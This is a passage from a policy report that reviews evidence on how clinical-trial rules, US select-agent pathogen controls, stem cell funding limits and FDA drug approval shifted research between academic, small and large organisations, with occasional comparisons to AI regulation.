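The Commission paid for a wider study, the European Forum for Good Clinical Practice's *Impact on Clinical Research of European Legislation (ICREL)* (2009). The researchers surveyed regulators, ethics committees, companies and non-commercial sponsors, and compared 2003 with 2007. About a hundred eligible non-commercial sponsors replied. The table gives the average number of full-time-equivalent staff they had working on each task.

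| Task | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to regulators and ethics committees | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Coordinating and monitoring trials | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Reporting on drug safety | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Quality assurance | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Together this is about five extra staff per organisation, although they were running no more drug trials than before. These averages include some very large institutions. The median respondent filed only four applications in 2007, so it had few trials to spread a fixed cost over.

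The average time between finishing a trial's plan and enrolling the first patient rose from 144 to 178 days. Regulators' decisions had become faster, taking 49 days on average in 2007, so they weren't the cause. ICREL's researchers suspected that the extra time went on preparing applications, negotiating contracts with hospitals, and waiting for national authorities that worked to different timetables.

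In *The impact of the 'Clinical Trials' directive on the cost and conduct*, Hearn and Sullivan (2007) studied eight UK units that run academic cancer trials and found that costs had doubled and trials took longer to start. Charities fund much of this work, and a charity with a fixed budget can pay for only half as many trials if the cost of each one doubles. Applications from Cancer Research UK, a large charity, fell by about half.

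Companies' costs rose too. They needed about twice as many staff to handle trial approvals, and their insurance premiums rose by more than 800% because insurers began charging for each study instead of once a year. Non-commercial sponsors' insurance costs rose by only 20%, which wasn't statistically significant. Insurance premiums therefore don't explain why academics fared worse across Europe, whatever effect they had in Italy in 2009.

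Large and medium-sized companies increased their number of trials by about 30% despite these costs. Small companies had no increase, so in this respect they were more like universities than like large drug companies. This suggests that an organisation's size and resources mattered at least as much as whether it was academic.

ICREL found that the non-commercial sponsors that were busiest in 2003 had lost the most trials by 2007, while the least active ones had gained some, which goes against the idea that small institutions suffer most. The researchers' explanation is that the busiest sponsors ran more multinational trials and had to deal with more sets of national rules. Chance may be a simpler explanation. Organisations that had an unusually busy year in 2003 would probably have run fewer trials in 2007 under any law, and those that had an unusually slow year would probably have run more.

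### Was the Directive responsible?

The UK's 57% fall probably overstates the Directive's effect. The Department of Health was already concerned about a decline that began in 2003, before the Directive applied. The UK also reorganised its ethics committees, and many local health service trusts set up their own scientific committees, so a trial at several hospitals needed more approvals. Hospitals also disagreed about who would pay if a patient was harmed. In 2006 the department introduced standard contracts for trials, which Hartmann thinks helped to stabilise the numbers for a while.

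The single-sponsor rule is also a doubtful explanation for the UK's fall. Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles found that countries with tax-funded health systems, including the UK, could more easily settle who was liable for academic trials.

Some of the burden came from institutions doing more than the law required. When McMahon, Conway and colleagues asked the UK regulator about the detailed GCP guideline that drug companies follow, it said the UK had not made the guideline the legal standard. Their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* (2009), reported that auditors were still holding academic trial centres to it. The researchers wanted academics to go back to the legal minimum. If they were right, the government could have saved many trials just by giving clearer guidance.

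Germany's figures are misleading in the other direction. Before August 2004, researchers there didn't have to tell the regulator about exploratory trials with little or no intervention, so the count included these trials only after that date. Doctors and academic groups ran most of them. Hartmann estimates that counting them might have raised the earlier totals by 10 to 20%, or roughly 150 to 300 trials a year. If most of those were academic, Germany's apparent 31% rise in non-commercial trials was really a fall.

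Drug trials did not collapse across the EU either. The number of new trials rose from 3,969 in 2005 to 5,028 in 2007, then fell to about 4,400 in 2010. No comparable EU count exists for the years before May 2004. Who does the research can also change while the total stays stable. Regulators told ICREL that commercial applications rose by 11% between 2003 and 2007 while non-commercial ones fell by 25%. Non-commercial numbers varied so much between countries that the fall wasn't statistically significant, and ICREL's researchers said they could not prove from their data that the Directive had caused the changes.

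The European Commission considered other explanations for the decline after 2007. It dismissed cuts in public research funding because they came too late to affect the figures. It accepted that hospital salaries had risen and that patients were harder to recruit, but argued that the Directive made both problems worse. It concluded that the Directive was an important cause but not the only one. The Commission was trying to replace the Directive at the time, so it had a reason to stress the law's faults, but its conclusion fits the national figures well.

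At the Medical University of Vienna, applications for academic drug trials fell from 110 in 2000 to 40 in 2006, while applications for commercial ones went from 183 to 184. These figures come from *Academic Research Under the Clinical Trial Regulation* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2017), by the pharmacologist Ernst Singer of the university's ethics committee. The comparison helps to rule out causes that would have affected both kinds of trial, such as a shortage of patients or nurses, but not a loss of public funding, which would have affected only academic trials.

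Data from single institutions can also exaggerate the decline in academic trials. Berdel cites a Helsinki ethics committee where academic cancer drug trials fell from 20 in 2003 to 5 in 2005. In *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007*, Hemminki, Virtanen and colleagues (2013) reviewed the files of ethics committees across the country and found that drug trials without a commercial sponsor fell only from 47 in 2002 to 41 in 2007, while industry trials rose from 180 to 214. They name the Directive as one possible cause of a wider decline in Finnish clinical research, along with tighter hospital budgets and lower state subsidies.

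Overall, the evidence suggests that the Directive reduced academic drug research in several countries, and that the size of the reduction depended heavily on what each government did.

Hemminki and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the lost trials were badly planned and that closer oversight had stopped them, but they had no data on quality. The Vienna committee looked back at academic trials submitted in 1998 that the Directive would have covered, and found 23 papers from them in well-regarded journals. The trials were small, with a median of 19 participants, and posed minimal risk. Singer believes the paperwork stopped much of this kind of work.

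It is also unclear whether patients became safer. Most delegates at a 2007 conference organised by the Commission and the EU's drug regulator thought the Directive protected participants better. But most of ICREL's respondents saw no significant improvement, and the survey wasn't designed to measure safety.

### From trials to registries

Many of the doctors who gave up drug trials switched to another kind of research. Berdel reports that the society for childhood cancer research in Germany, Austria and Switzerland went from 33 trials under the drug law in 2002 to 2 in 2017, while its clinical registries increased from 1 to 28.

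A registry collects information about patients whose doctors treat them in the usual way. It can reveal complications or hospitals with poor results, and it doesn't have to meet the legal requirements for a drug trial. But researchers don't assign treatments at random, so they can't easily tell whether one treatment is better or whether doctors gave it to healthier patients. Registries therefore can't replace the trials that groups like these had run, which improved cure rates for many childhood cancers by testing one change to the standard treatment after another.

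A count of the hospitals doing childhood cancer research might show no change over these years, since the same doctors at the same hospitals could be running the registries. But they lost the ability to do one type of study. A similar change happened around Münster, where academic drug trials fell from 6 in 2006 to 2 in 2012 and registries rose from 1 to 11. Commercial trials there also fell, from 38 to 29. Companies may have made the same switch on a smaller scale. ICREL recorded more observational studies by companies, though the increase wasn't statistically significant, and suggested that some companies had changed their designs to avoid the Directive.

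Two other reforms affected German university hospitals during these years. From 1998 the hospitals became legally independent and hired more lawyers, who took over decisions that doctors used to make. In 2003 Germany began to change how it paid hospitals, and many university hospitals went into deficit. Berdel blames the combination of these two reforms and the Directive for the decline in academic trials.

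Berdel estimates that a small early-stage trial at one hospital now costs about €200,000 in legal and administrative work alone and takes more than a year and a half to start. The entire 1981 trial cost 60,000 Deutschmarks, or about €30,000, not adjusted for inflation. These are one doctor's estimates. In 2012, a university trials centre asked for €160,000 to handle part of the sponsor's duties for a 20-patient study.

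Universities had founded such centres to do this work, and commercial research firms sold the same service, sometimes at a lower price. So specialists did appear, as one would hope when a rule has high fixed costs, but many academics couldn't afford to hire them. Some turned to a drug company with an interest in the results, and the company could then ask for a say in the study's design.

### The 2014 Regulation

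Regulation 536/2014 replaced the Directive, though problems with its online portal delayed it until early 2022. A sponsor now submits one application through the portal for all the EU countries where a trial will take place. Several institutions can also share the role of sponsor.

While preparing the new law, the Commission considered exempting non-commercial sponsors entirely. Delegates at the 2007 conference had argued that protection should depend on a study's risk, not on whether anyone hoped to profit from it. The Regulation follows that principle by creating a category of low-intervention trials, which use approved drugs in a standard way and add only minimal risk. Sponsors of these trials, whether companies or universities, face lighter rules on monitoring, record-keeping and tracking the drugs, but must go through the same application procedure as everyone else.

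Singer describes the category as an attempt to make academic studies easier, but expected it to help mainly large trials that compare standard treatments and to do little for the small experiments that Vienna had lost. For a study of 19 people, the application may be the main obstacle. Singer wanted ethics committees to be able to exempt small, low-risk studies from the Regulation case by case.

The total number of trials shows little sign of recovery. The EU received about 200 new applications a month from January 2023 to January 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2025*, and 208 a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to RAPS's *EU makes progress toward 2030 clinical trial goals*. At the 2026 rate, the EU would receive about 2,500 a year, compared with 4,400 new trials in 2010, when the UK was still a member. These totals combine commercial and non-commercial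 trials, so we can't tell from them whether universities and other non-industry sponsors have regained the 40% share they had under the Directive.

The single application may have helped companies more than academics. Companies favour multinational trials, while academics mostly run trials in one country and so usually didn't have to apply in several. EMA and its partners are now trying to get non-commercial sponsors to run more multinational trials, and in 2025 opened a helpdesk for them, as EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* reports.

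## Restrictions on research materials: dangerous pathogens and embryonic stem cells

The Clinical Trials Directive made drug trials harder to run, but researchers could still get the drugs. Since the early 2000s, a US laboratory has needed government approval just to keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or any of several dozen other pathogens and toxins. Laboratories can therefore lose access to these materials, as well as spending money and time on compliance. In 2001 the US government also stopped funding research on newly created lines of human embryonic stem cells. Economists and policy researchers have studied how both restrictions affected who did the research.

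### How the select agent rules work

The first pathogen rules followed a 1995 purchase of plague bacteria. Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used a false letterhead to order three vials by mail from a US culture collection. No law prohibited him from having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories to register before sending or receiving certain pathogens and toxins, which became known as select agents.

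In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with the bacterium, but the one it received was probably incomplete (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Laboratories that only kept stocks didn't have to register at the time.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 extended the controls to possession. A laboratory must now register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, listing its agents, the people who will have access to them, and where and why they will use them. Inspectors visit before the agency approves the registration. The laboratory must also follow a security plan, keep an inventory and get permission for every transfer.

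The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. Those it rejects include people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism. According to the National Academies' *The Current Regulatory Environment*, Congress reportedly based these criteria on a law about who may buy a handgun. Approvals originally lasted five years and now last three.

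In 2012 the government added stricter rules for 13 "Tier 1" agents, including anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories must keep these agents behind three physical barriers, with an intrusion alarm and guards or police who can arrive within 15 minutes. They must also keep assessing whether their staff are suitable. The barriers and alarms are mostly fixed costs, while the cost of vetting rises with the number of staff.

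### Why papers per dollar fell

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. It also tracked research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. The table shows the average number of papers per million dollars of research funding. The percentage changes and cost increases are calculated from those averages.

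| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Change | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −82% | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | −57% | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | −35% | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But papers on *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the select agent rules don't cover, also became about 50% more expensive. If whatever raised those costs affected the other two fields equally, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

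The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola still rose, because funding grew faster than papers per dollar fell. For the anthrax total to rise, funding must have grown more than 5.7 times. Civilian biodefence funding as a whole, which covers much more than these two pathogens, grew almost eightfold, from $690 million in 2001 to $5.4 billion in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009).

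This new money is also the main reason not to blame the rules for the whole fall in papers per dollar. It arrived at about the same time as the laws and paid for different work. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received about $1.5 billion of new biodefence money in 2003, and its document *Ebright QAs* gives the goal as developing medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments. Tests to support a drug's approval require more staff and far more documentation than basic research. They also compete with basic research for space in the highest-security laboratories (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012, *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*). A dollar spent on such tests would probably produce fewer papers even without security rules.

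Some of the money went on buildings. The Scientist's *Biocontainment labs awarded* reports more than $380 million in federal grants for 11 high-security laboratories, including about $120 million each for Boston University and the University of Texas Medical Branch. If the funding totals include construction grants, they make the research look less productive than it was, because laboratories produce no papers while they are being built. Morse adds that animal studies at high containment are expensive, and that universities were making researchers pay more of their own salaries from grants. Morse, who worked for the CDC and co-chaired the committee behind the original 1996 rules, has some reason to defend them, but these are good objections. The comparison with *Klebsiella* helps account for general increases in research costs, but not for the effects of a biodefence boom.

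The rules probably accounted for some of the increase. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research money for required security upgrades. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that researchers told Elizabeth Casman, who worked on the Dias study, that they had spent money on guards, cameras and walls. Some said the paperwork doubled the time their work took. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, needed about a month to get clearance in 1998. By 2010 new staff waited six to nine months, though the army has additional rules.

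### Which laboratories left and which joined

Dias and colleagues found that more organisations published on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, and that organisations collaborated more. They had expected research to become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the pathogens. Military laboratories also worked more with outsiders. New authors entered the field, but authors also left at a higher rate than before, which didn't happen in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some of those who left were students who had finished their degrees.

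Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research and shrank in anthrax research. The rules aren't an obvious explanation for the anthrax decline, because it was in studies that didn't require live, virulent bacteria, where one would expect the rules to matter least. The new funding could easily explain why more institutions joined, and it may have hidden an effect of the rules that would have been visible if budgets had stayed flat.

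The Congressional Research Service reports that about 200 organisations transferred or destroyed their select agents instead of registering, compared with 386 that had registrations in early 2009. This is fairly direct evidence that the rules reduced the number of places where people could do this research. However, we don't know how many of the 200 were actively using their pathogens, and some may only have had old samples.

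The number of registrations has since fallen to 230, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run. The 2024 figures by type are approximate because the programme publishes them as percentages.

| Type of organisation | 2009 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 117 | 83 | −29% |
| State and local government | 127 | 67 | −47% |
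| Federal government | 71 | 30 | −58% |
| Private, including non-profit | 71 | 51 | −28% |

Universities' share of registrations rose from 30% to 36%, so the rules don't seem to have driven out academics in particular. Government laboratories had the largest losses.

Not all of these lost registrations mean that research stopped. The 2009 list of select agents included the organisms that cause Rocky Mountain spotted fever and valley fever, but neither was on it by 2015, so a laboratory that studied only those diseases could give up its registration and continue its work. The number of registrations fell from more than 400 at the end of 2012 to 291 at the end of 2015, after both the tighter Tier 1 rules and the removal of some agents.

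Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people at universities, companies and public laboratories about the effects of the rules in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018). The interviews were too few to show how common each problem was, but they help explain why public laboratories were vulnerable. Many universities kept costs down by rearranging their buildings so that fewer people had access to Tier 1 agents. Public health and veterinary laboratories often have open, shared spaces, so they would have had to vet nearly everyone, which could cost more than $2,000 per person. Veterinary laboratories were also about 40 years old on average and needed major building work to meet the security standards.

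Several universities told Berger and colleagues that they had hired few or no new select agent researchers in recent years but had continued to hire tuberculosis researchers. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis also requires a high-containment laboratory but isn't a select agent. The difference in hiring suggests that the select agent rules deterred universities more than the general cost of high containment did, although changes in research funding could also have contributed.

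Small and medium-sized developers of vaccines and treatments usually pay contract research organisations to do their select agent studies, and at least one large drug company closed some of its own laboratories and hired contractors instead. The contractors charge more to cover the cost of security, and the government ends up paying because it funds most of this work. The rules have therefore created business for specialists, as ethics review did for independent boards. But unless the government increases the budget, it gets less research.

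### When safety rules slow research on defences

Much of the research on restricted pathogens aims to protect people from them. Scientists need live anthrax bacteria to test whether a vaccine works, and they face the same checks as anyone else who wants to use the bacteria. Some experiments can use weakened strains or harmless relatives, but the results may not apply to the dangerous pathogen. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that the rules could make society more vulnerable to biological attacks and natural epidemics by slowing work on countermeasures.

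The government added the SARS coronavirus to the select agent list in 2012. Berger and colleagues found that many researchers then closed their SARS programmes and switched to pathogens that weren't on the list. One researcher, who had worked with a select agent before, switched mainly to avoid the paperwork. Seven years later, a close relative of the SARS virus caused the covid-19 pandemic. No one can know what the abandoned projects would have discovered, but they concerned a type of virus for which the world later needed vaccines and treatments.

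Fear of making a mistake also led some veterinary laboratories to stop testing for select agents. They worried about the paperwork and possible penalties, especially during an outbreak. A laboratory that finds a select agent while testing samples from sick animals doesn't need a registration. This exemption was supposed to keep such testing going, but the laboratory must still report the finding within seven days. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes the case of Tom Foral, a graduate student who faced prison and heavy fines for saving anthrax samples that he should have destroyed.

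Even a sensible rule can take money away from research. In 2015 investigators discovered that Defense Department laboratories had sent out anthrax samples that might still have been alive. From 2017 every registered laboratory had to prove that its own methods of killing a select agent worked. This cost between about $100,000 and several million dollars, depending on the number of agents and methods, and the money came from research budgets. The federal select agent programme didn't say clearly how much proof was enough, so university safety committees were reluctant to approve any method. Almost a year later, several laboratories were still waiting for permission to use their methods on viruses.

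Foreign rules add to the problem. When a US soldier died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, doctors sent the body to a German institute for study. Hensley's army laboratory then tried unsuccessfully for nine months to get a sample of the virus. Outsiders who study the dangers of AI models could face a similar problem if developers restrict access to the models.

### The security case

Dangerous pathogens have come from legitimate laboratories. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the army's infectious disease institute for 30 years, sent the anthrax letters. The National Academies point out that laboratories hold purified strains of the most dangerous pathogens and employ people who know how to grow them. A check for past convictions might well miss someone like Ivins, which helps explain why the 2012 rules require continuing assessment of staff.

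Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 88 possible losses of select agents and no thefts. Investigators confirmed only one loss out of 3,412 transfers, a shipment that a courier company had destroyed by mistake. Laboratories again reported no thefts in 2024. This record is consistent with the rules working, but thefts may have been just as rare before. Locking up laboratory stocks offers limited protection because someone with the right training can isolate many select agents from soil, animals or plants. The rules matter most for agents such as smallpox that no longer exist in nature.

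In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. Their complaints are mainly about how the rules work in practice. For example, Casman describes a requirement to record the exact volume of a sample when moving it between containers in the same laboratory. The government could drop requirements like this without giving anyone new access to the pathogens. A stricter tier for the most dangerous agents also helps, because lighter security is then enough for the rest.

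The select agent rules are still in force. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with the agents, and inspectors made 196 visits that year. The rules are the only federal ones on laboratory safety and security with enforceable legal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). However, they cover synthetic viral genetic material only if it can produce an infectious virus, so they don't apply to shorter sequences (*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, 2026).

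For other risky experiments, the government relies mostly on conditions attached to its funding. Policies from 2012 and 2014 required extra review of federally funded work that could be misused to cause serious harm, if it used any of 15 agents in any of seven kinds of experiment. Critics have worried especially about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability and can make a pathogen more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for the most dangerous work of this kind and to write a stricter policy. A privately funded laboratory can avoid conditions like these, but it must still follow the select agent rules if it uses a listed pathogen.

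### Stem cells and limits on federal funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Creating a new line meant destroying an embryo, and Bush did not want the government to encourage this. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. The policy was a limit on funding rather than a compliance cost, although universities did have to keep work on new lines separate from federally funded research. It is still a useful comparison for AI safety rules because it made a research material much harder for some institutions to use than for others.

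In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the policy's effect on US research. They counted the papers that cited important early work on stem cells, separating US papers from those written elsewhere, and did the same for a field of biology that the policy didn't affect. If US research fell behind the rest of the world after 2001 in stem cells but not in the other field, the policy was the likely cause. Dias and colleagues had an unregulated bacterium for comparison, but no similar way to separate the effect of the pathogen laws from that of the surge in funding that came with them.

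Furman and colleagues estimate that US stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below the level expected without the policy. Most of this shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the gap narrowed in later years. Researchers at elite US universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery.

Elite universities probably found it easier to attract private donations and set up separate laboratories. Foreign partners could use newer cell lines with money from their own governments. New state funding, such as the $3 billion California voters approved for stem cell research in 2004, may also have helped. The national total could therefore recover even if researchers at less wealthy universities remained shut out. The select agent rules are harder to get around this way because they apply whoever pays for the research.

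## Drug approval in the United States since 1962

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it needs premarket approval, which the FDA grants based on evidence that the drug is safe and works. Private funding doesn't exempt anyone from this requirement, though it let some stem cell researchers get around Bush's funding limits. Economists have argued since the early 1970s about whether the requirement shifted drug research to large companies, and some people now propose a similar system for AI models.

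### What Congress added in 1962

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling it. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes four main changes to drug regulation. Companies had to prove efficacy, meaning that a drug did what they claimed, which required many more tests. They had to send the FDA animal test results and a trial plan before giving the drug to people. The FDA gained control over advertising claims, and drugs were no longer approved automatically if it did not respond within 60 days. Reviews took about seven months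 on average before 1962 and 27 months from 1967. Critics thought that requiring proof of efficacy was expensive and did not address the problem with thalidomide, which was its safety, something the 1938 law already covered.

Most of the cost comes before a company applies for approval. Researchers first test a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Phase 1 trials then check its safety in about 50 people, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in a few hundred, and phase 3 trials, which average 630 people each, are meant to establish whether it does. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the cost of each stage from trial contracts and other data for 2000 to 2018. The figure for studies after approval is their total minus the cost of the other stages.

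| Stage | Average cost (2018 dollars) | Chance of reaching the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | $11.8 million | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | $7.1 million | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | $21.0 million | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | $89.3 million | 65.5% |
| FDA review | $2.6 million | 88.3% |
| Studies after approval | $40.9 million | n/a |

The stages of development cost a total of $172.7 million for a drug that succeeds, and phase 3 accounts for more than half of that. But only 8.5% of compounds get from the first stage to approval, and a company also has to pay for its failures. Including them raises the average to $515.8 million per approved drug. Adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere during development raises it to $879.3 million.

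Not all of this is compliance cost, because companies would do some drug testing even without a legal requirement, if only to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

### Did the law reduce the number of new drugs?

Between 1957 and 1961, companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs based on compounds never sold in the country before) in the United States. Between 1967 and 1971, they introduced 76. Sam Peltzman's 1973 study is the best-known attempt to estimate how much of this fall the law caused.

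Peltzman assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market. He estimated this relationship from 1948–1962 data, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors, and used it to project how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. He then compared the projection with the actual numbers and attributed the whole gap to the law. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile of Peltzman, reports the resulting estimate of the harm as $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

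The obvious weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that it attributes the effects of any other change after 1962 to the law. Grabowski and colleagues list several other possible causes: scientists might have used up the easiest discoveries during the 1950s, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law, and safety testing had become more sophisticated and expensive.

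The FDA also replied that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Peltzman had checked a version of this claim using the judgements of hospitals, expert panels for state welfare programmes and the American Medical Association. By these measures, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective before 1962, and the share was about the same afterwards. If the law had mainly removed useless drugs, the share should have fallen. New drugs' share of total drug sales dropped from 20% to 5.5%, roughly in line with the fall in their number. The FDA's own assessments were too inconsistent to settle the question. In *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, Grabowski (1976) compared four assessments the agency made between 1971 and 1974. Their counts of important drugs introduced in 1959 ranged from 4 to 21.

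The idea that scientists were running out of discoveries was harder to test. In 1972, the economist Martin Baily used the number of drugs introduced in earlier years as a measure of this depletion, and found that both depletion and regulation had raised costs. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the depletion measure no longer had a statistically significant effect.

They compared the United States with the United Kingdom instead. British companies worked with the same science, and thalidomide had affected Britain directly, but the UK did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. For each country, the researchers divided the number of new drugs discovered and introduced there by research spending about five years earlier. In the United States, the number of drugs per million dollars fell from 0.232 in 1960–61 to 0.039 in 1966–70, a nearly sixfold decline.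 In the UK, it fell from 0.408 to 0.144, slightly less than a threefold decline.

Some worldwide cause was therefore at work, and something else had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug in the United States. Their regressions put this extra increase at a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. They attributed it to the 1962 amendments and calculated that it made up more than a third of the total rise in costs. This effect is large, but well short of Peltzman's conclusion that the law explained everything.

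A comparison with the UK can rule out causes that affected both countries equally, such as a shortage of discoveries, but not other changes that, like the law, occurred only in the United States. The British figures also start in 1960, so they can't show whether the two industries had been moving in parallel before the amendments.

The UK introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in the United States had to meet the American rules too. Both would have made the British decline steeper, so the comparison probably underestimates the effect of the US law. The researchers deliberately chose assumptions that were more likely to make their estimate too low than too high. The number of drugs per dollar also doesn't measure how many people the law protected from harmful or useless drugs.

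### Which companies lost

A doubling of costs would matter less to a large company than to a small one. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) examined which companies were still introducing new drugs. They measured each company's innovation by its new drug sales in the first three years after each drug's introduction.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
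| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four most innovative companies' share of innovation | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The fall from 51 companies to 23 is partly due to the drop in new drugs. With a third as many, fewer companies would have had one even if each company's chances relative to the others had stayed the same. The figures for the four largest companies are better evidence, because their share of innovation almost doubled while their share of total sales hardly moved. This happened only in the last period, which makes sense if many of the drugs introduced in the mid-1960s were already well advanced when the law changed. The finding therefore depends on five years in which a few very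 successful drugs could have made a big difference.

The leading companies were also multinational. The eight most innovative companies in 1967–71 each had factories in at least eight foreign countries. They could sell a drug abroad and learn from the results while the FDA was still reviewing it. The FDA was unwilling to rely on foreign data, but these companies could test many compounds abroad and repeat the trials in the United States only for the promising ones. A company with no foreign operations could license its drug to a foreign partner, but finding a partner and negotiating terms was expensive.

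Companies increasingly tested and launched new drugs abroad first. Of the 57 US-discovered drugs that reached the UK in 1960–62, all but six were on sale in the United States by the same year. Of the 28 that reached the UK in 1972–74, 18 arrived in the United States later or had not arrived at all. Before 1966, the 15 large companies that did most of the industry's US research tested virtually all their new compounds first in the United States. In 1974, they tested about half of them abroad first. Some research had therefore moved abroad as well as between companies, though only about 15% of US companies' research spending was abroad in 1974.

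Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) combined the two approaches, using the UK as a control and separating US companies by research budget. FDA regulation caused "devastating" losses of research productivity at the smaller companies. The largest had only moderate losses and apparently came out ahead, because they faced less competition and gained sales worth more than the productivity they lost.

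This fits Salop and Scheffman's model, in which a costly rule benefits a dominant firm. It is also some of the clearest evidence that a safety rule can shift research towards large organisations. The UK control has the same limits here as before. If large US companies had pulled ahead after 1962 for some other reason, such as better marketing, their gains would appear in the comparison as an effect of regulation.

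### Familiarity and lobbying at the FDA

Large companies also get their drugs approved faster. Stigler's theory predicts that they used their political influence to arrange this. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested that explanation against others, using 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. The researchers had company data for only 538 of these drugs.

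Nearly all earlier studies had looked only at drugs that the FDA approved. Carpenter and colleagues also included drugs that it had not approved, and the estimated advantage of company size more than doubled. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved over 40% of drugs from companies with annual sales above $13.4 billion, but only 15% of those from small companies. A company with sales of $5.8 billion could expect approval about two months sooner than one with $2.1 billion.

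Their main explanation is familiarity. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, withdrawing it won't repair the damage to the agency's reputation, so reviewers have good reason to wait until they feel sure. They usually feel sure sooner about a company whose work they have seen many times. The researchers measured familiarity by counting each company's previous submissions. About six extra submissions were associated with approval three months sooner. Familiarity accounted for 30% to 55% of the large companies' advantage, depending on how mergers were treated in the model.

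Patient groups and press coverage accounted for another 15% to 20%. The FDA tends to move faster on diseases with well-funded patient organisations or a lot of news coverage, and large companies may be better at choosing those diseases.

The evidence for political influence was much weaker. Foreign companies can't legally contribute to US election campaigns, yet they got approval about two months sooner than US companies. Older companies, which one might expect to have better connections, waited longer than young ones. Lobbying spending sometimes seemed to speed up approval, but in nearly every version of the analysis the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for previous submissions.

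These tests used two years of lobbying spending to represent two decades, because figures were available only from 1997. They also lacked data on drugs that companies abandoned before applying. If small companies gave up during trials because they expected a long wait, the real advantage of size is larger than the estimate. The study examines how the FDA applied the law, so it can't show whether large companies influenced what Congress wrote in 1962.

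Familiarity is a hard advantage for a regulator to remove because it can arise without anyone acting improperly. In the researchers' theory, a well-known company with a slightly worse than average safety record can still get faster approval than an unknown one. The effect of previous submissions halved after 1992, when Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees to fund its reviews. But the overall advantage of size barely changed, so something other than familiarity must explain more of it after 1992.

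### Small discoverers and large developers

Small companies discover most new drugs, even though the requirement to prove efficacy is still in force. If drug approval left research to big companies, as one might conclude from the studies so far, small companies should be marginal by now.

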